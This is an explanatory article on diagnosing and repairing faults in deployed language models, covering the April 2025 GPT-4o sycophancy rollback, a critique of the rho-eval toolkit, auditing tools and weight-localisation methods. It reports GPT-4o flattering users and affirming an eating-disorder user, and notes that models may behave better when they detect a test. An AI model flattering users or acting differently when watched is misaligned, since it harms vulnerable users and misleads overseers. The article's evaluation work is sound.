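# Repairing the behaviour of a deployed language model: diagnosis, compression, targeted fine-tuning and re-testing

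## What is behavioural repair, and when is it chosen over retraining or rolling back?

Behavioural repair means changing a trained language model to remove one unwanted pattern from its answers while leaving the rest of its behaviour unchanged. Such a pattern, called a behavioural fault, may be a habit of agreeing with false claims, repeating popular myths or treating groups of people unequally. Crashes and slow responses are not behavioural faults. Repair changes the model's weights, the numbers set by training, and developers seldom try it first. In April 2025, OpenAI faced a behavioural fault in public and handled the emergency without repair.

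### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. When one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations, the model replied with sayings that praised hunger. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, credits this example to Bloomberg.

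Late on Sunday night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The update combined several changes that had each looked good alone, including a new reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first, shorter public account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed its own focus on short-term feedback. A thread on its community forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o / OpenAI News 2025* (2025), dates that account to 29 April.

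The checks missed the fault because OpenAI had no pre-release evaluation for sycophancy. Automated evaluations gave good results, and the small group of users who tried the update early liked it. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the other results. Any repair that starts from measurement has the same limitation, since it can only fix faults that somebody thought to measure.

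### The other remedies and what they cost

Rolling back takes little engineering if a good earlier version exists, but the developer loses the update's other changes, which in this case included work on memory and fresher data. A rollback also can't reduce a fault below its level in the earlier version. OpenAI described the restored GPT-4o as "more balanced", and its staff had been discussing the model's sycophancy risks for some time before April.

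A new system prompt is faster still, and OpenAI credited its Sunday-night change with mitigating much of the harm. But a new prompt doesn't change the weights, so the fault may return when someone runs the model under a different prompt. A filter, a second program that checks each answer before the user sees it, doesn't change the weights either. It suits faults that show in the wording, such as slurs. Flattery is harder to catch, because whether "your plan is excellent" is sycophantic depends on the plan.

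Steering adds a fixed vector to the model's intermediate values every time it runs. In *rho-eval* (2026), Bryan Sanchez, who wrote the repair toolkit discussed below, tested steering on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an openly downloadable model with about seven billion weights. The best setting raised the model's score for resisting sycophancy from 0.120 to 0.413 but lowered its score for detecting social bias from 0.773 to 0.543. On another model, Mistral-7B, he found no layer at which steering helped noticeably against sycophancy. In *IRepair* (2025), Imtiaz, Singh and colleagues object more generally that runtime remedies often treat symptoms and can add computation to every answer, which limits their use where responses must be fast.

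The remaining options change the model's weights. Direct editing changes a few selected weights, typically to correct a single fact. Researchers developed the editing framework *REPAIR* because fixing one mistake often breaks something else. Fine-tuning trains the model further on examples of the wanted behaviour. It costs far less than training a model from scratch, but the model can learn more from the examples than the developer intended. Jin, Ni and colleagues report in *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* that ordinary fine-tuning can shift a model's internal representations in ways that make it worse at subjects it wasn't fine-tuned on.

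Retraining addresses the cause of a behaviour if that cause lies in the training data or the reward signals. Retraining a large model is too expensive for nearly everyone except the original developer, but it may be the only full cure for sycophancy. Experts whom Fortune (2025) consulted after the withdrawal thought that targeted interventions might bring small improvements, but that a complete solution would require substantial changes to how companies develop and train models.

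Repair means editing or fine-tuning the model, and it suits a firm in the opposite position to OpenAI's. OpenAI had a decent earlier version and controlled every running copy of the model. With 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, speed mattered most, so it rolled back and left changes in training for later. A firm that has downloaded an open model with a fault that was there from the start has no better version to return to, and it usually has neither the data nor the money to retrain. If it also wants the fix to be part of the weights and does not want to pay for a check on every answer, it will consider repair.

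### An idea from software engineering

Programmers have long had a routine for fixing bugs in software that customers already use. They find the faulty lines, patch them while changing as little else as possible, and rerun the old tests to check that nothing else has broken, a step called regression testing.

Imtiaz and colleagues, who applied this routine to language models, trace it to earlier work on programs and neural networks. Program slicing, which dates from 1984, narrows a program down to the statements that can affect a chosen result. In 2015 Mechtaev and colleagues built a repair method that looks for the fix that changes a program's structure least. In papers published in 2020 and 2022, researchers applied slicing to neural networks. They ran selected data through a network and used the strength of each neuron's response to identify the relevant parts. They wanted to simplify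 networks or to keep vulnerabilities from carrying over when a network is adapted to a new task. *IRepair* uses slicing to choose which part of the model to train, and freezes the rest.

The analogy with repairing code is imperfect. A single weight in a language model can contribute to many answers, whereas a line of code mostly does one job. A behavioural fault is also defined by how often something happens across a range of inputs, while a test of a line of code passes or fails. A repairer therefore has to show by experiment that a fault has a location at all, and that a patch there will leave other behaviour unchanged.

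### Inside a transformer layer

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, 28 of them in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Each layer has an attention part and an MLP part, and each part adds its result to the vectors it receives.

Attention moves information between tokens. Three weight matrices multiply every token's vector and produce a query, a key and a value. The product of one token's query with another token's key is a score for how much the first should draw from the second. A function named softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to one, and the token receives a mixture of the values in those shares. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, and $d_k$ for the length of a key, the formula is

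$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

A layer runs several of these computations in parallel, each called an attention head. A fourth matrix, the output matrix, combines the heads' results and writes them back into the token's vector. Roughly, the query and key matrices determine where a token gets its information, and the value and output matrices determine what that information is.

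The MLP (multilayer perceptron, also known as the feed-forward network) works on each token separately. In its basic form it multiplies the vector by one matrix, sets negative results to zero and multiplies by a second matrix:

$$\text{MLP}(x)=\max(0,\;xW_1+b_1)\,W_2+b_2$$

The older slicing methods fail on transformers because of the difference between the two parts. In a network that sets negative values to zero, a slicing method can ignore a neuron with a negative input. Imtiaz and colleagues give a counterexample from attention, in which a query of −3 and a key of −5 multiply to 15. This is by far the highest score in its row, so two negative numbers determine where the token attends most. They therefore rank layers by how much the model's error measure changes when each layer's weights change slightly.

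### Cutting a matrix down

Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any matrix as a sum of simple parts, ordered by size:

$$W=\sigma_1u_1v_1^{\top}+\sigma_2u_2v_2^{\top}+\dots\qquad \sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots\ge 0$$

Each part responds to one direction of input, $v_i$, and answers in one direction of output, $u_i$. The singular value $\sigma_i$ gives its strength. A matrix with only one such part has rank one. For a two-by-two example, take

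$$\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix}=4\cdot\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}+2\cdot\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The singular values are 4 and 2. Rank truncation keeps the parts with the largest singular values and drops the rest, so truncating to rank one leaves a matrix with 2 in every entry. The input (1, 1) still produces (4, 4), but (1, −1), which used to produce (2, −2), now produces (0, 0). That kind of input has lost all its effect, even though no rank-one matrix is closer to the original by the usual measure, the sum of squared differences. Whether the loss matters depends on what the model used the (1, −1) direction for, which can't be determined from the singular values.

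Engineers mostly truncate matrices to save space. A square matrix with $n$ rows, truncated to rank $r$ and stored as two thin factors, takes $2nr$ numbers instead of $n^2$, so this saves space only when $r$ is less than $n/2$. Sanchez's toolkit keeps 70 per cent of the singular values by default, and at that setting a square matrix stored as factors would take 40 per cent more space. In his project description, reproduced by the open-source index Ecosyste.ms (2026), he instead justifies truncation by arguing that it removes noise from the attention matrices and keeps the directions that carry factual knowledge, which would make it part of the repair.

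### Training on the fault

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues a model's training on pairs of a prompt $x$ and a wanted answer $y$. It adjusts the weights $\theta$ to lower

$$L(\theta)=-\sum_t\log p_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

which amounts to raising the probability of each token of the wanted answer, given the prompt and the tokens before it. Developers already use SFT in ordinary production. OpenAI applies it to a broad set of ideal responses, written by people or by existing models, before the reinforcement learning stage in which the sycophancy of April 2025 arose. A repairer applies the same procedure to a narrow set. Against sycophancy, that might be prompts in which a user asserts something false, paired with answers that politely disagree.

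Full fine-tuning lets every weight move. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes the original matrix $W$ and trains a small addition to it:

$$W'=W+BA$$

Here $B$ is tall and thin, $A$ is short and wide, and their shared inner dimension $r$ caps the rank of the change. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and $r=8$, training adjusts 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million, a 256-fold reduction. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins from the unaltered model. A developer who keeps the addition in a separate file can undo the repair by leaving it out. A small addition can still have wide effects, because the matrix's output changes for any input with a component along one of the eight rows of $A$, even if that input is unrelated to the fault.

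### The four steps of rho-surgery

The *rho-surgery* command in the Python package *rho-eval* applies these techniques in a fixed sequence. Sanchez (2026), in *rho-eval v2.5.1*, describes it in one line: diagnose, compress, LoRA SFT, verify. The rest of the toolkit's documentation makes clear what kind of operation each term refers to.

1. Diagnose. The package audits the model on eight behaviours: factual accuracy, toxicity, bias, sycophancy, reasoning, refusal, deception and over-refusal (declining harmless requests). It does so with ready-made test items, or probes. For factual accuracy it shows the model true and false versions of a statement and records how probable the model finds each one; the model writes nothing itself.
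2. Compress. The toolkit's compression method, CF90, truncates the query, key and output matrices to 70 per cent of their rank. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that makes 84 matrices, three in each of the 28 layers. Sanchez warns users to cut value matrices only slightly and never to touch the MLP.
3. Fine-tune with LoRA. Sanchez's own variant of SFT adds a second term to the training objective, which pushes the model to keep the better and the worse text of a pair apart.
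4. Verify. The audit runs again, and the user compares the scores before and after.

The fourth step, re-testing, comes after all the changes have been made, whereas some other repair systems, such as FORGE, test each repair before keeping it. Re-testing also has to catch side effects, meaning unintended changes in other behaviour. Sanchez claims a beneficial side effect, that repairing sycophancy also reduces bias, but in his own steering experiment the two scores moved in opposite directions.

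All of this is recent work by one person, Sanchez. He opened the project's repository on 21 February 2026 under the name *knowledge-fidelity*, merging his earlier projects on compression and on detecting false beliefs. The toolkit did not yet list *rho-surgery* in version 2.2, but it did in *rho-eval v2.3.0*. The supporting papers, of which there were eight by version 2.5.1, are on Zenodo, which accepts deposits without peer review. Their DOIs are listed on the package's page at PyPI, the public index of Python software. Web searches found no peer-reviewed version of any of the papers and no replication by anyone else.

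The documentation needs to be read with some care because parts of it are inconsistent. It advertises 1,826 probes, but its counts by behaviour add up to 1,533. *rho-eval v2.5.0* lists one of the eight papers as *Small Models Can Learn Complex Behaviors — They Just Need the Right Examples*. In the next release, the same DOI has the title *Contrastive Pretraining Teaches Format Generation, Not Behavioral Knowledge*, which suggests the opposite, but the list of key findings on the same page still opens with the earlier, more hopeful claim.

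## How are the faults measured before a repair?

A tester can measure a behavioural fault by letting the model write answers and reading them, or by giving it finished texts and recording how probable it finds each one. The second way is much faster and takes less labour. In the sample audit in Sanchez's *rho-eval*, the toolkit runs 706 probes in 47 seconds, and nobody has to read or grade anything. But the numbers concern texts that the model didn't write, and interpreting them takes some work.

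### Teacher-forced confidence

Given the start of a text, a language model produces a probability for every possible next token. Normally the software then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. In teacher forcing, the tester supplies the next token from a fixed text, whatever the model would have chosen. *Confidence Cartography* (2026), the model card for an earlier tool by Sanchez, describes the procedure. The tool splits the text into tokens, runs the model over it once, records the probability of the actual next token at each position, and averages these probabilities.

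Testers commonly average the logarithms of the probabilities. For a text $x$ of $T$ tokens, the mean log-probability is

$$c(x)=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}\log p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

The sum starts at the second token because nothing comes before the first. The result is never above zero, and the closer it is to zero, the higher the probability the model assigns to the text. Dividing by the number of scored tokens keeps long texts from scoring badly just because they are long.

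An example pair is "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and "The capital of Australia is Sydney", where each word counts as one token. The probabilities in this table are invented.

| Scored token | True version | False version |
|---|---|---|
| capital | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| of | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Australia | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| is | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Canberra / Sydney | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Mean log-probability | −1.99 | −2.17 |

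The true version scores 0.18 higher. The four shared words add −9.25 to the total of both sentences, while the last word adds only −0.69 or −1.61. Each sentence's score therefore depends mostly on how predictable its ordinary words are, and only the difference between the two scores relates to Australia's capital. If the sentences had ten scored tokens instead of five, the same last words would produce a gap half as large.

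A true sentence can also score lower than its false version because it contains a rarer word or an awkward phrase. A careful author keeps the two versions as alike as possible, but the words that make one of them false still have to differ.

### Common beliefs and true beliefs

Sanchez first used the measure to look for false beliefs. He took popular false memories, such as the misquoted film line "Luke, I am your father", and compared a model's confidence in the right and wrong versions. He then used Spearman's rank correlation (ρ) to check whether the ratio between the two confidences followed the share of people who held each false belief in a 2022 YouGov survey. This correlation measures how closely two rankings of the same items agree, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse.

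Sanchez tested seven open models from the Pythia family, with 160 million to 12 billion weights. He reports in the paper's abstract that the correlation was 0.718 over 13 items for the model with one billion weights, and 0.652 for two others. The model card gives nine items for the 0.652, but the p-value of 0.016 fits 13. In a separate test on 25 pairs of medical claims, a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights classified 88 per cent correctly.

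He concludes that confidence tracks how readily a belief spreads in the training text, not whether it is true. This makes little difference for most facts, such as the capital of France, because most of what people write about them is right. But a model can also be confident in a popular myth, and myths are a large part of what a factual audit should catch. It is still useful to know when a model prefers the false version of a myth, but its preference for some other statement is weak evidence that the statement is true.

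### The probes in rho-eval

Sanchez's *Knowledge Fidelity* (2026), the toolkit's first release, had 31 probes, all factual. *rho-eval v2.6.0* (2026) covers eight behaviours and adds a separate pressure test. The table lists the probes itemised in v2.6.0, which total fewer than the advertised 1,826.

| Behaviour | Probes | Where they come from |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 206 | General knowledge, false memories, medical and everyday myths, items derived from TruthfulQA |
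| Bias | 357 | 300 questions from BBQ, plus two smaller sets |
| Sycophancy | 150 | Anthropic's model-written evaluations |
| Toxicity | 200 | ToxiGen, half toxic and half harmless statements |
| Reasoning | 100 | GSM8K school mathematics, with flattery added in front |
| Deception | 100 | Honest and deceptive answers from Anthropic's HH-RLHF data |
| Refusal | 150 | Pairs of harmful and harmless requests |
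| Over-refusal | 150 | Harmless requests that sound risky |
| Pressure test | 120 | Claims about logic, popular beliefs and clinical or technical matters |

Most of the larger sets come from established research datasets, which is a strength of the toolkit. But each measures something narrower than its name in the left-hand column.

BBQ consists of short stories and questions about people from different social groups. Sanchez uses 300 questions whose stories contain the answer. For example, a story might say that a grandfather repaired a computer after his grandson had failed to, and then ask who was bad with computers. A model that answers "the grandfather" has followed a stereotype instead of the text. BBQ also has versions that leave the answer out, where the right response is that nobody can tell. Stereotypes can influence responses far more in those versions. Sanchez's questions test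 reading comprehension as much as fairness, so a good score on them doesn't show that a model would do well when the answer is missing.

In the sycophancy items, users describe themselves, often state a view, and then ask a question about philosophy, language-technology research or politics. The sycophantic answer is the one that suits the user. In Sanchez's *rho-eval v2.2* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, scored 0.047, which means that it gave the sycophantic answer about 95 per cent of the time. Sanchez interprets this as agreement with 95 per cent of users' false claims, but most of the questions were about matters of opinion.

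If a question has two options and users are evenly split, a repairer should aim for a score of around 0.5, because a model that ignored the user's view would still match it about half the time. A score close to 1 would mean that the model contradicts nearly every user, which is also a fault.

The toxicity probes present the model with hateful and harmless statements about minority groups and test whether its probabilities distinguish the two. They do not test whether the model writes hateful text when provoked.

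### What the score "rho" means

In version 2.6.0 Sanchez describes the score for all eight behaviours as a Spearman correlation. His own sample audit of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct shows that this can't be right for at least three of them:

| Behaviour | Printed rho | Printed count | Count as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 0.773 | 232/300 | 0.773 |
| Sycophancy | 0.120 | 18/150 | 0.120 |
| Reasoning | 0.420 | 42/100 | 0.420 |
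| Factual accuracy | 0.746 | 48/56 | 0.857 |
| Toxicity | 0.614 | 72/100 | 0.720 |

For bias, sycophancy and reasoning, rho is the share of probes on which the model did what Sanchez wanted. A sycophancy score of 0.120 means the model did so on 18 of 150 probes.

The factual score does look like a rank correlation, but the documentation doesn't name the two quantities that it ranks. The small probe sets help to narrow them down. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of item $i$, and there are $n$ items without ties, Spearman's formula is

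$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The toolkit must be ranking the items by two different numbers and correlating the rankings. With five items, a rank correlation can only be a multiple of 0.1. Sanchez's scores for his five medical probes include 0.100, 0.300, 0.900 and −0.700, and all the others are multiples of 0.1 too. The scores can't be shares, because a share is never negative. They also can't come from correlating the confidence of all ten texts with a true-or-false label, because that correlation can't exceed 0.87 and one of the scores is 0.900.

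In the original study, the second number was the survey result. General-knowledge probes have no survey result, and a user who adds a probe in *Knowledge Fidelity* supplies only a true text, a false text, a topic and an identifier. The two numbers are therefore most likely the model's confidence in the true text and its confidence in the false text. This is an inference from the published numbers, which could be checked against the code.

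If that is correct, the factual rho doesn't measure whether the model scores true statements above their false versions. Suppose a model gives three true statements the scores −1, −2 and −3, and gives their false versions −0.5, −1.5 and −2.5. Both sets of scores put the statements in the same order, so rho is 1, even though every false version scores higher than the true one. Almost any model should get a fairly high rho, because the two versions share most of their words, as in the Canberra example.

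The toolkit's own results show this. On 15 items derived from TruthfulQA, the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B has a rho of 0.596 but gets 40 per cent right. On the five medical items, its rho is 0.100 but it gets 80 per cent right. The count, which the toolkit returns alongside rho, is the better measure of whether a model prefers true statements.

The toxicity score doesn't match its count. In version 2.2, Sanchez also reports a toxicity rho of 1.137 after one training run, but neither a share nor a correlation can exceed 1. The number may be a difference in log-probability or some other quantity on a different scale, but the documentation includes no explanation.

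The starting scores also vary within the same release. *rho-eval* gives Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a factual score of 0.746 in the sample audit and 0.474 in the steering experiments, and a reasoning score of 0.420 in one place and 0.010 in another. The 0.746 is also the model's score on a 20-item subset, so the sample audit may have paired a score from 20 probes with a count from 56. A before-and-after comparison is useful only if both audits use the same probes and software version. The overall mean that the toolkit prints, 0.5346 in this example, doesn't help with the comparison either, because it averages proportions with at least one correlation.

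### Subtracting one score from another

Version 2.2 defines cognitive dissonance as the bias score minus the sycophancy score. Sanchez interprets it as the gap between what a model knows and how it behaves. It is 0.653 for Qwen, 0.664 for Mistral and 0.853 for Llama, and he concludes that Llama "knows the truth" but has been trained to suppress it.

The gap is the share of BBQ stories that a model reads correctly minus the share of opinion questions on which it departs from the user's view. Both scores are shares, so they can be subtracted, but the two sets have no questions in common. A model can understand a story about a grandfather and a computer without hiding any knowledge from users when it answers questions about philosophy. The large gap for Llama shows that the model reads well and agrees with users very often.

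To show that a model abandons something it knows, a tester has to ask the same question with and without pressure. Sanchez does this in the toolkit's pressure test, which presents each claim neutrally and then under rising levels of pressure, including flattery, appeals to authority and gaslighting. The test then subtracts the score under pressure from the neutral score. In the example for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the overall score falls from 0.82 to 0.66, with the largest fall on popular myths, from 0.75 to 0.48.

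Llama's results on this test don't fit the idea that it knows the truth and hides it. Its neutral scores were close to zero, at 0.08 for logic and 0.03 for popular myths. It lost only 0.03 under pressure, and 78 per cent of the probes counted as "unbreakable", but Sanchez warns that this isn't resilience, because the scores could hardly fall any further. If the neutral scores are right, they are evidence against his claim that Llama has the strongest grasp of the truth among the three models.

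### Audits that read the model's own answers

To measure a fault in a model's written answers, testers need prompts that could trigger it. For sycophancy, they can ask a factual question and, if the model answers correctly, object: "Are you sure? I think it's the other one." They then calculate the share of correct answers that the model abandons. Testers run each prompt several times because the software usually picks tokens partly at random, so the model may keep its answer on one run and abandon it on the next.

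A simple program can grade answers that consist of a letter or a number. Free text has to be read, and in large audits the reader is usually a second language model, called the judge. It receives the prompt, the answer and written grading instructions, and returns a mark. With a judge, testers can look for flattery or subtle condescension, which a list of forbidden words would miss. But judges make errors. They tend to favour long answers, and a judge that is itself prone to flattery may not mark it down. Testers can check a judge by having people grade a sample of the same answers. They also need to use the same judge and instructions before and after a repair, or they may mistake a change in the grading for a change in the model.

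Some faults only develop over a long conversation, so a fixed list of prompts won't find them. Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool for finding such faults, in October 2025. The tester describes a scenario in a few sentences. An auditor model then plays the user, makes up the results of any tools the tested model tries to use, and can go back to an earlier point to try a different approach. Afterwards, a judge model grades the whole conversation for deception, sycophancy and other behaviours. In Petri's first trial, Anthropic ran 111 scenarios on 14 models.

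The tested model may detect that the situation is artificial and behave better than it would with a real user. In Petri 2.0, released in January 2026, Anthropic added new scenarios and a check on how realistic the auditor's messages are.

An auditing agent is good at finding faults that nobody thought to test for, which was OpenAI's problem with GPT-4o. It is less useful for comparing a model before and after a repair, because it takes the conversation in a different direction each time. A repairer can use the agent to discover the fault, then turn the conversations that exposed it into a fixed set of prompts for the comparison.

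### Do the probabilities predict what a model writes?

A model can give the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one and still not write it. In the Canberra example, the model passes the probe, but if the software picks tokens according to their probabilities, the model will write "Sydney" one time in five. A model could also pass by giving the true answer a probability of 0.05 and the false one 0.02, yet it would nearly always write something else.

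In version 2.6.0, Sanchez reports that base models, which have had no training in following instructions, often give the right answer a high probability but fail to produce it when they write freely. He found this gap in every base model he tested, from 0.5 to 7 billion weights, but not in instruction-tuned models with at least 1.5 billion weights. Nearly all chat assistants are instruction-tuned, so the second result would help auditors if it also held for the faults they measure. But the examples he gives for this diagnostic use exam-style benchmarks such as MMLU and TruthfulQA, and a match on exam questions doesn't establish a match on flattery or bias, where the model has to respond to a person.

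Independent work on a related measure is less encouraging. *"My Answer is C"* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) tested instruction-tuned models on multiple-choice questions, comparing the option with the most probable first token to the option chosen in the written answer. The two disagreed in more than 60 per cent of cases in the worst settings. Models with heavy conversational or safety training did especially badly, partly because they begin with words like "Sure" or decline to answer. Rho-eval scores whole texts, which avoids some of these problems, so the figure doesn't apply to it directly. But the result shows that an instruction-tuned model's probabilities and written answers can disagree.

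Research on toxicity gives some indirect support for measuring more than the output. In *Aligned Probing*, Waldis, Gautam and colleagues examined more than 20 models and found that those which encode the toxicity of their input more strongly tend to write less toxic text. They measured the models' internal representations, though, not the probability of given statements. A repairer who cares about what users see would still have to look at some answers.

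The quick audit is therefore reasonable for screening many models or many versions of one model. Before anyone changes the weights, the fault should also appear in text the model writes.

### What a diagnosis has to deliver

A result like "Sycophancy: 0.120, fail" is too vague to start a repair from. Sycophancy can mean praising a bad business plan, adopting a user's politics or giving up a correct answer, and each fault may need different training examples. A usable description is specific enough for a reader to recognise the fault in a transcript, for example "the model withdraws a correct factual answer when the user objects without giving a reason."

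Diagnosis also requires measuring how often the fault occurs with and without the suspected trigger. Suppose a model gets a question wrong in 60 per cent of conversations where the user objects, and in 55 per cent of conversations where the user says nothing. Most of the problem is ignorance, though without the second figure it could be mistaken for severe sycophancy. Training the model to stand firm would then make it defend its mistakes.

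The conditions under which a fault appears determine what the repair examples should look like. The fault may appear only under a certain system prompt, in one language or after many turns. A repairer who has tested only single questions in English therefore needs to test the model in other conditions before choosing the examples.

Finally, the repairer has to decide what must stay the same and measure it before the repair. This includes general abilities, such as arithmetic, and the behaviours closest to the fault. For example, a model that has learned to resist unfounded objections should still change its answer when the user is right.

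## Can a fault be traced to particular weights, and does that help to fix it?

Researchers can often find a small part of a model on which a fault depends, but it is less certain that finding it helps them to fix the fault. This search, called localisation, could show the repairer where a change will work best. It could also protect other behaviour, because the repairer can freeze the rest of the weights.

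The argument for protection is easy to write down. *Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation in LLM Post-training* (2026) divides a model's channels into a set $T$, which the target task needs, and a set $P$ with all the others. When an unrelated input $h_0$ passes through the updated model, the weight changes $\Delta W_j$ shift the result by

$$\Delta h=\sum_{j\in T}\Delta W_j h_0+\sum_{j\in P}\Delta W_j h_0$$

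Freezing the channels in $P$ makes the second sum zero. The first sum remains, so the protection depends on unrelated inputs making little use of the channels in $T$.

### Four ways to search

Gradient importance needs the least computation of these methods. The repairer runs the model on texts that show the fault, computes an error measure $L$, and works backwards through the network to get $\partial L/\partial w$ for every weight $w$. A large value means a slight change in that weight would change the error a lot. Adding up the absolute values of these gradients within a matrix or layer gives its score. Sanchez's toolkit scores weights this way on its factual probes, and *IRepair* uses a related measure to choose layers. But a gradient only describes the effect of small changes, and a weight may score highly because it handles the grammar of the probes.

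Activation patching tests a component by swapping internal values between two runs. The best-known version, causal tracing, works like this for the sentence "The Space Needle is in the city of":

1. Run the model normally and save its internal vectors. In one example, the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
2. Add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" and run the model again. The probability drops to 0.001.
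3. Repeat the noisy run, but at one token and one layer, put back the vector from the normal run.
4. Measure how much of the lost probability returns, then do the same for every other token and layer.

The score for each position is

$$\frac{p_{\text{restored}}-p_{\text{noisy}}}{p_{\text{normal}}-p_{\text{noisy}}}$$

To trace sycophancy, a repairer could run the model on the same question with and without the user's opinion, then swap activations from one run into the other, one position at a time. Each swap needs a separate run, which is slow in a large model. Attribution patching, one of the methods compared in *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024), uses gradients to estimate the effect of many swaps at once.

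Ablation switches a component off, usually by setting its output to zero, and repeats the behavioural test. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that ablating particular attention heads can remove particular capabilities. But a fault can also disappear because the ablation has damaged the model. In a 2026 search for the source of sycophancy, a researcher found that the three highest-scoring heads all passed a control test on science questions. Ablating them also cut the model's agreeableness score from 99 per cent to 51, 57 and 82 per cent, which a control test on capability alone would have missed.

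The last method compares the faulty model with an earlier version that doesn't have the fault. The repairer can subtract one set of weights from the other, or run both models on the same prompt and copy activations from the earlier model into the faulty one. This suits a firm whose own fine-tuning caused the fault. A firm that downloaded an open model with the fault already in it can use this method only if an earlier version without the fault is available.

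FORGE localises faults to tokens in a text, not to weights, so it doesn't depend on any of these methods.

### The objection from fact editing

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether the best place to change a fact in a model is where the model stores it. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights, could complete correctly. They estimated how strongly each MLP layer carried each fact using causal tracing. They then replaced the fact with a false one using ROME, an editing method that makes a rank-one change to one MLP matrix.

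The tracing results didn't predict where editing would work. At layer 6, ROME's usual target, the correlation between tracing score and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success across all the edits, and adding the tracing scores raised this to 94.8 per cent.

These percentages overstate the case a little, because ROME scored above 96 per cent at every tested layer except the last, so there was hardly any variation to explain within most layers. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods, including ordinary fine-tuning of one or five layers, and other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. The choice of layer alone then explained 58.5 per cent of the variation on average. Tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points, even when they designed the editing task to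 resemble causal tracing as closely as possible.

Their explanation is that a transformer builds up information over many layers, so an edit in one layer can override what others contribute. Tracing shows where information passes through the model, which is not necessarily where a change would work best. The experiments covered short factual prompts and two fairly small models, so they don't settle whether the same is true of sycophancy or bias. But they do set a standard for later work, which has to show that a repair at the location found by the search beats the same repair elsewhere.

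### RESCUE

In *RESCUE*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) search for the weights behind a model's mistakes and then train only those. They use Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on mathematics and medical questions whose final answers a program can check. Each MLP in these models has three matrices, and each row of a matrix produces one number. They search for rows to switch off in these matrices, but not in attention.

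They first run the model on a set of questions and keep its correct answers as a clean set. For each wrong answer, another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, writes a corrected version with as few changes as possible. In one example, a shopper gets 20 per cent off a \$200 leaf blower, and the model subtracts \$20. The corrected answer subtracts \$40, adjusts the total and changes nothing else.

The search gives every row a trainable number that determines whether the row is on or off, while the model's own weights stay frozen. Training adjusts these numbers to lower

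$$L=L_{\text{corr}}+\lambda_1L_{\text{clean}}+\lambda_2\,\bar m+L_{\text{sens}}$$

The first term falls as the corrected answers become more probable, and the second falls as the clean answers do. $\bar m$ is the average of the on-off values, so the third term slightly favours switching rows off. The last term favours switching off rows that help with correction and protects those that the clean answers depend on. A limit on each matrix caps the number of rows the search can switch off.

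This stage uses teacher forcing, so it can miss rows that matter only when the model writes by itself and an early slip leads the rest of the answer astray. Liu and colleagues therefore continue with reinforcement learning. For each question, the model with its current rows switched off writes four answers. A program checks the final result, and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct grades the reasoning. If answer $k$ gets reward $r_k$, and the four rewards have mean $\bar r$ and standard deviation $s$, its advantage is

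$$A_k=\frac{r_k-\bar r}{\max(s,\epsilon)}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The on-off numbers then move so that answers with a positive advantage become more probable and the others less so. If an update harms the clean set too much, the procedure returns to the last acceptable selection.

Finally, a pruning step switches rows back on in groups, as long as the error stays fixed. The rows that remain off are the "error circuit". To repair the model, the developers switch these rows on again and train small additions to them on the corrected answers, with extra weight on the final result.

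On a mixed set of errors from the GSM8K school mathematics problems, the circuits contained 1.49 per cent of the MLP rows in Qwen and 1.40 per cent in Llama. The table compares the repaired models with models given plain LoRA training and with models repaired without reinforcement learning or pruning. The last column gives the average score on eight benchmarks that the repair did not target.

| Model and method | GSM8K | Other benchmarks |
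|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, unrepaired | 80% | 66.6% |
| LoRA | 88% | 66.8% |
| Without reinforcement learning and pruning | 87% | 65.0% |
| RESCUE | 91% | 66.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, unrepaired | 73% | 62.4% |
| LoRA | 50% | 56.6% |
| Without reinforcement learning and pruning | 73% | 60.0% |
| RESCUE | 77% | 61.3% |

RESCUE did best on GSM8K with both models, and on Llama it avoided the severe damage that LoRA caused. The smaller leads are less certain. Every benchmark score is a whole percentage, and the averages match those whole numbers exactly. This suggests that each benchmark had about 100 questions, though rounding the scores before averaging would have the same effect. With 100 questions, RESCUE's lead over LoRA on Qwen would be three answers.

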